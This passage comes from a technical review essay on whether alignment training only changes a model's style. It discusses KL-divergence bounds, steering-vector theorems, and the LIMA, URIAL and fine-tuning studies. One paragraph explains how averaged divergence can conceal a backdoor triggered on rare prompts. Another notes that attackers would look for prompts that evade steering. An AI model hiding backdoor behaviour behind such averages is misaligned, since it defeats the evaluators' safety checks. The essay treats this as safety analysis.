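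*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models on tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases it needed only a few bits from one example. In controlled experiments, the pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge. The measure also predicted when LoRA would perform worse than full fine-tuning.

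EDL depends on the training method as well as on the model. If a few bits unlock a dangerous skill, evaluators have good evidence that it was latent. If one method needs many bits, another method or a better prompt might need fewer, so a high EDL does not prove that the skill was absent.

### Distance from the original model

Bounding how far behaviour can shift requires a measure of the distance between outputs. This is usually the KL divergence, which context distillation uses as its training objective. For a given prompt, let D be the KL divergence of the changed model's distribution over whole answers from the original's, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of answers can change by at most √(D/2). If D = 0.1, the probability of a harmful answer can rise by at most about 22 percentage points.

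A sharper bound holds when harmful answers were rare to begin with. If their probability was q and is now p, then

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D.

For q = 0.1% and D = 0.1, p can be at most about 3.7%. No count of bits can provide this kind of limit on behaviour. The limit could support a safety claim if the original model was safe and D was known to be small for the prompt in question.

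Researchers usually measure the average divergence over many prompts, which can hide a backdoor. If one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger and the models agree on all the others, an average of 0.1 allows a divergence of 100 on the triggered prompts, enough to turn an answer with a probability of e^(−100) into a certainty. Divergence also adds up over tokens, so 0.001 per token becomes 1 over a 1,000-token answer, and Pinsker's inequality then allows a change of up to 71 percentage points.

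Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on divergence, as in Morris and colleagues' experiments on competition mathematics. The penalty discourages large shifts but doesn't rule them out, since a high enough reward can outweigh it.

### Linear gains and quadratic losses from steering

For a steering vector, the natural measure of size is its length. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, prove one theorem about how steering of strength r improves a chosen behaviour and another about what it does to other abilities. They score behaviour as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, which gives a number between −1 and 1. If the score is B₀ without steering, the first theorem guarantees a score of at least

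tanh(Δλr + artanh B₀).

Here λ relates the steering strength r to the shift it causes in the last layer, and Δ measures how well that shift separates aligned answers from misaligned ones. Equivalently, steering multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least e^(2Δλr). Starting from a score of −0.5 with Δλ = 1, steering of strength 1 guarantees a score of at least 0.42, and strength 2 at least 0.90. The guaranteed score rises roughly linearly with steering strength before levelling off near 1.

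The second theorem concerns questions unrelated to the behaviour, such as ones about medical genetics. Wolf and colleagues assume that the steering shift acts like random noise on the scores of correct and incorrect answers. Suppose it raises one wrong answer's score by x and lowers another's by x. Their weights in the softmax are then multiplied by e^x and e^(−x), which average to about 1 + x²/2. The linear effects cancel and a quadratic one remains. For a question that the model originally answers correctly with probability P₀, the theorem gives an upper bound on the new probability:

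P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) α (1 − ε)(1 + c²r²/2)).

The constant c measures the strength of the noise, ε is the probability of answers left out of the analysis, and α, between 0 and 1, reflects how loose the bound is.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that weak steering is worthwhile because its benefit grows in proportion to r and its harm only to r². Their theorems don't quite prove this. The second theorem gives an upper bound on helpfulness, which guarantees that strong steering does damage, but guaranteeing that weak steering does little damage would require a lower bound. The upper bound is also loose. With P₀ = 0.8, α = 0.25 and ε = 0, it allows 94% accuracy at r = 0, where the true figure is 80%.

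The case for weak steering therefore rests on experiments. Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B towards refusing harmful requests and disagreeing with racist statements, and steered its chat version in the opposite direction. The behaviour scores followed the predicted curve, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to change their sign. At that strength, the models lost only a little accuracy on multiple-choice questions about law, medicine and computer science. But the theory seems to describe the shape of the curves better than their scale, since the values of Δλ that fitted the curves were between 0.5 and 3, while direct measurements of the activations gave 0.1 to 0.4.

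According to the first theorem, strong enough steering can overcome any adversarial prompt on which the shift still separates good answers from bad ones. An attacker would look for prompts on which it doesn't. Strong steering also makes the model less useful, so the guarantee is weakest at the lower strengths people would want to use.

The trade-off may not apply to fine-tuning. Wolf and colleagues show that one step of preference training is equivalent to steering with a strength equal to the learning rate. But training takes many small steps on many kinds of examples, and later steps can repair damage done by earlier ones. The second theorem requires the side effects to behave like random noise, which they no longer do under these conditions.

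## Whether the evidence shows that alignment only changes style

The claim that alignment only changes style became prominent in 2023, when two studies of chat models seemed to support it directly. Work on newer models has since weakened much of that evidence. The claim is also ambiguous. It can mean that the words alignment changes are stylistic, that a prompt could have had the same effect, that the model already had the abilities it shows after alignment, or that the change can be described briefly. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

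### The evidence from 2023

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment teaches it which formats to use when interacting with users. They inferred that a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a model, which is easier to test than the hypothesis itself.

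"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, most of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. People judged its answers to 300 test prompts at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback.

An undated forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, argues that these results count against the corollary, partly because they include no benchmark tests. The training data also taught more than format, since 13 of the example answers partly or fully refused a harmful request, and deciding which requests to refuse is a matter of content. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

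To measure the effect of alignment, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 queries. At each token position, they gave the base model the query and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly greetings, connecting words and safety phrases, while facts usually appeared where the two models agreed.

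This method can make an important change look small, because the base model always receives the chat model's earlier words. Suppose the chat model answers a burglar's question with a 50-token refusal that begins "I cannot", where the base model would have written "I would". If the base model predicts the other 49 tokens correctly, the method records 98% agreement, although the two models would have given opposite answers. "Cannot" was one of the tokens that changed often.

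Lin and colleagues also tried to replace tuning with URIAL, a prompt containing general rules and three worked examples. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5. With the prompt, the base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the tuned version, and the base version of Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74, against 4.67. Llama-2-7B did slightly worse with the prompt than with tuning.

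The URIAL prompt did more than set a style, since in one of its three examples the assistant declines to help with torturing a friend and suggests alternatives. Llama-2-7B's safety score rose from 1.57 with a plain template to 4.29 with URIAL. Lin and colleagues also note that models may still need tuning for mathematics, coding and interactive agents.

### Whether a prompt matches instruction tuning

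Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models. They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | First answer, prompt | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, prompt | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
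| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The URIAL prompt matched tuning on first answers for only two models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested. It fell short on the other models, especially on follow-ups. Part of the original success also came from the decoding settings, which control how a model picks its words. With the settings that Lin and colleagues used, the base Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

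Adding examples raised scores on first answers, but the gains stopped after 10 to 30 examples. The examples also had to be correct. When Zhao and colleagues paired each of URIAL's three questions with the answer to another, Llama-3.1-8B's score on first answers fell from 6.95 to 5.69. With six examples, it fell from 7.81 to 2.13. If the prompt had conveyed only a general style, swapping the answers should have made much less difference.

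In these comparisons, tuning used far more data than the short prompt did, so Zhao and colleagues also gave prompting and fine-tuning the same examples. On first answers, the two did about equally well on Mistral-7B-v0.2 with up to 50 examples, and prompting did better on Llama-3.1-8B with 3 to 30. On follow-ups, fine-tuning did better than the base model and prompting did worse, although the examples for both were only single questions and answers. Prompts with two-turn examples raised the follow-up score of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still below the tuned model's 7.73.

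For small data sets, prompting and fine-tuning can have much the same effect on questions like those in the examples. The results don't support the broader claim that a short prompt can replace the full post-training of a modern assistant.

### Four meanings of "only changes style"

Someone who says that alignment only changes style may mean any of the following:

- The words that change are stylistic.
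- A prompt can reproduce the change.
- The base model already had the ability.
- The change is short to describe.

None of these implies the next, and the last does not imply the first.

Prompting cannot produce some stylistic changes. Genewein and colleagues showed that no sequence of flips can adapt an ideal predictor pretrained on coins of every bias to an equal mixture of two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time. If "Hello" and "Hi" replace heads and tails, the same limit applies to a population in which half the writers use "Hello" 20% of the time and half use it 80% of the time, even though only the greetings change.

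A prompt can also supply what the base model lacks. If the prompt contains a company's unpublished price list, the model can answer questions about prices, as it could after successful fine-tuning on the list. The prompt reproduces the effect of the fine-tuning even though the base model didn't know the prices.

A change to a model can require a long description even if it uses only abilities the model already has. Suppose a company tosses a coin for each of 10,000 topics to decide whether its model should answer or refuse, then trains the model to follow the results. The base model could already write both answers and refusals, but the results contain 10,000 bits. By the counting bound, a change with a much shorter description is very unlikely to reproduce them.

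Finally, a small change to a model can affect the content of its answers. Wang, Engels and colleagues found that adding one vector can switch a model from cautious to risky choices. An assistant that recommends a gamble instead of a savings account has changed its advice, even if its tone and formatting stay the same.

### From equivalence to superficiality

The correspondences between prompts, vectors and weight updates seem to offer a more rigorous route to the same conclusion. The argument goes like this:

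1. A prompt, a steering vector or a low-rank update scores as well as alignment training.
2. It is therefore equivalent to the training.
3. Such a small change cannot add an ability, so the base model already had it.
4. Training that only brings out existing abilities changes only style.

Equal scores establish behavioural equivalence only on the chosen tests. On MT-Bench, prompting and fine-tuning on the same few examples scored about equally on first answers but not on follow-ups, so an experiment limited to first answers would have missed the difference. The argument that alignment only changes style needs something close to all-input equivalence, because alignment matters most on inputs that nobody thought to test.

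The theorems don't show whether alignment only changes style. Input-specific equivalence holds for any change of weights, including pre-training, which isn't superficial, so it can't show that a change is superficial. First-order equivalence holds for almost any kind of change that is small enough, so it indicates little about what a change does.

Equivalence on all inputs would justify the second step, but it is rare. The exact identities for biases and LoRA updates don't show that ordinary post-training amounts to adding a vector or a low-rank update.

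The third step is sound for some changes. An update of 208 bits must rely heavily on the base model for whatever it achieves. But "small" can describe very different amounts of information. A LoRA update can hold millions of bits, and a prompt can contain a whole document. Even a single vector can turn "and" into "or" within a layer. Whether the base model "already had" the new function depends on whether having its parts counts as having the function.

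Even if the earlier steps of the argument are true, it doesn't follow that alignment only changes style. A base model can write honest answers or lies, and it can write a warning about a poison or a recipe for it. Alignment training is largely meant to determine which of these it writes. A model that stops lying may have gained no new ability, but it no longer lies to the person asking, which is more than a change in style.

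### Gains that keep growing with data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the corollary about small data sets on tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 or so examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that require combining two facts. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law,

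P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6, which would take a model from 30% to 48%. The law must eventually break down, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

They also used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. Sorting the errors separates learning a task's format from getting better at the task, which LIMA's preference ratings could not do.

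Such ratings can mislead by favoring a much less accurate model. In a further comparison, one Llama-3-8B model was trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the problems on the GSM8K test, and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's own judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA model 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K model 0.24% of the time.

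This is strong evidence against the corollary if "enough" examples means enough to reach the best possible score. It is weaker evidence that training taught new abilities, because fewer reasoning errors could mean that the model learned to reason better or that it learned to use its existing skills more reliably, as Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge. Reinforcement learning on steering vectors also produces large gains in mathematics, so a gain that requires many examples may not require a complicated change to the model.

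Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. For each event they wrote a direct question and one that required a further step, such as naming the father of the artist with the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. They compared the base model with a version they had first trained to answer two-step questions about older facts.

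| Percentage correct | Base, direct | Base, two-step | Trained first, direct | Trained first, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the news | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| After fine-tuning on the news | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| With the event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

The two-step questions are the better test because the direct questions were part of the fine-tuning data. The base model improved from 12% to 37% on the two-step questions, so fine-tuning can add usable knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that prior training in reasoning helps a model absorb new facts. However, fine-tuning on the news added 28 points for the model with that training and 25 for the base model, so most of the reasoning-trained model's lead existed before it was fine-tuned on the news. Reasoning training made a clearer difference when the event was in the prompt, where the gains were 44 points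 with it and 22 without.

These results refute the claim that fine-tuning cannot teach facts. The original hypothesis is only that, in practice, models get their knowledge "almost entirely" from pretraining. Adding 100 news items to a model that already knows millions of facts is consistent with that.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the objection about growing gains by including the target score in the hypothesis. A short program may be enough to reach 78% on GSM8K even if the last few points require far more information. This makes the hypothesis consistent with the power law, but also harder to refute. They set no program length above which an adaptation stops being superficial, because they see no principled way to choose one. Their measure can therefore show that one adaptation is more superficial than another, but not whether either counts as superficial.

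They also write "adapted" instead of "aligned", to avoid confusion with the AI safety term. A short program for mathematics, translation or following instructions is no evidence about how much information it takes to make a model honest or have it refuse harmful requests in unfamiliar situations.

### What a change to the output layer can capture

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, proposed a more definite criterion. As Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe it, knowledge is superficial if a pretrained model can show it after training only its output layer, the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for each token. Superficial knowledge wasn't enough for good performance on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, so Chen, Perin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning for reasoning is not superficial.

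Changing the output layer can make a model more likely to output certain words, or change how its output depends on anything that a weighted sum of the final activations can detect, but it cannot combine features in more complicated ways. Suppose the final activations contain two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the model should output "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. The two "yes" cases, (1, 0) and (0, 1), add up to (1, 1), and so do the two "no" cases, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any weighted sum, with or without a constant, therefore has the same total over the "yes" cases as over the "no" cases, so it cannot be positive for both "yes" cases and negative for both "no" cases.

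Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that knowledge can be easy to reach even when a linear output layer can't access it. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B, the programs were long and their accuracy on GSM8K was low. In a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the output layer has about 524 million weights, while a steering vector has only 4,096 numbers. Yet steering vectors recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning on mathematics in several models, probably because a vector added in an earlier layer acts through all the non-linear layers after it.

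The same improvement can therefore be deep by the output-layer criterion and superficial by the number of trained parameters. In their reply, Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue convincingly against using the output layer as a general test of latent ability. But the original result still counts against the narrower claim that fine-tuning for reasoning only changes which words a model prefers at the end of its computation.

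### Changes in how a model uses what it represents

A model may contain the information needed for a correct answer and still answer wrongly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how post-training affects this gap in six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Laubrock used a score called d′ to compare the models' answers with those of probes trained on the models' activations. The score is positive if the judgments separate the two kinds of text correctly, zero if they don't separate them, and negative if they rank them in reverse.

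The probes did well, with median scores of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper articles and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' own answers mostly scored near or below zero, and post-training lowered their scores by 0.34 on average.

On negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training often had the opposite effect. Probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, so the information was already in the base model, but training changed which statements the model labelled true. The answers of the base model Apertus 1.5 8B scored −0.88, which rose to 4.54, the highest possible score, after supervised fine-tuning.

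To find where the change lies, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another. On the textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. Replacing only the first 8 of the base model's 32 layers with fine-tuned ones lowered its score to −0.50. A hybrid with the base model's first 8 layers and the fine-tuned model's remaining 24 scored 0.59. For negated statements, the important changes were mainly in layers 9 to 16.

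If post-training had changed only the output format, the upper layers should have determined the result. However, both hybrids scored outside the range of the two original models, so combining layers itself affects the scores. The experiment shows that the early layers are enough to transfer the difference in judgment between models, but it doesn't show that the difference arises only in those layers.

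Laubrock also copied activations between versions at particular tokens. From the middle of the network onwards, the versions differed mostly at the tokens after the text, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the text itself sometimes mattered. In OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned model's activations for the negated statement into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same method produced at most 23%. Laubrock sees these results as partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the models' representations of the texts mostly survive post-training.

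Laubrock fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 7B with rank-16 LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 judgments of whether a news text came from a person or an AI. Some runs used correct labels for the judgments, and others used random ones.

| d′ of the model's answers | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| New texts like those in training | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper articles | 2.18 | −0.06 |
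| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

The two kinds of run differed only in the labels, which contain at most 1,994 bits. This was enough to reverse many of the model's judgments, while probes trained on its activations worked about as well as before. The model did worse on chat messages because the signs of AI authorship in news indicated the opposite in chat. A probe trained on news in the base model made the same mistake, and its scores for individual messages correlated at 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers.

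This change is superficial in two of the four senses, because the base model already had the information and the labels are short to describe. But the model answered with a single word, "human" or "AI", so only the content of its answers changed. The experiment doesn't explain the decline after official post-training, because the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce it.

### Reasoning models

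Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, repeated Lin and colleagues' token comparison with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason at length. It differed from a small model without such training mostly on words like "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Within a sentence, disagreement fell from about 40% at the first token to 15% a few tokens later.

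Over a whole answer, however, disagreement first fell to about 20%, then rose and stayed near 30%. Disagreement between an ordinary chat model and its base model fell and stayed low. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions.

The models compared with the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the difference in size could explain some of the disagreement. It probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed closely with the large one from the start. Comparing the large model with its own base version would be more conclusive.

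The rebound itself is weak evidence of depth, since the model may simply keep starting sentences with "Wait". The effect of these words on what follows matters more. A reasoning model that writes "Wait" often goes on to check its work and may change its answer. Li and colleagues also had the large model write together with a weaker one, using a random draw to decide whether the large model would begin each sentence or the weaker model would write all of it. This preserved 86% to 100% of the large model's performance on four tests. In the sentences that the large model began, the weaker model took over only after the two had agreed on several tokens in a row, which limited its chances to go wrong there. Still, the result suggests that a few words that look stylistic can steer much of the reasoning.

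### Tests for a claim that a method is merely stylistic

Anyone who claims that an alignment method changes only style should have to say which of the four meanings they intend. If they mean that it leaves the content of answers unchanged, the method should pass these tests:

- **The same decisions in the same style.** Rewrite the answers of the original and the aligned model in one plain style, then compare the facts they state, the options they recommend and the requests they refuse. Any remaining differences should be no larger than those between repeated answers from the original model. Training that teaches a model to refuse new kinds of request will fail this test if it works.
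- **Objective scores.** Check factual and mathematical answers for correctness as well as asking which answer people or models prefer.
- **Single-word answers.** Ask questions that leave no room for style, such as whether a statement is true, and compare the probabilities of the possible answers.

If the claim rests on a prompt, vector or small update that imitates the method, the imitation should also pass the following:

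- **New situations.** It should agree with the aligned model answer by answer, not just on average, including on follow-up questions, long conversations and attacks that played no part in its design.
- **No borrowed content.** A prompt should not contain the facts or refusals that it is supposed to draw out of the base model. Removing them, or pairing its questions with the wrong answers, shows how much of its effect depends on them.
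- **Comparison with an unrelated change.** The imitation should match the aligned model much better than the same kind of vector or update can match a model with random changes to its weights. In image generators, fitted vectors reproduced a third or more of the effect of random updates.
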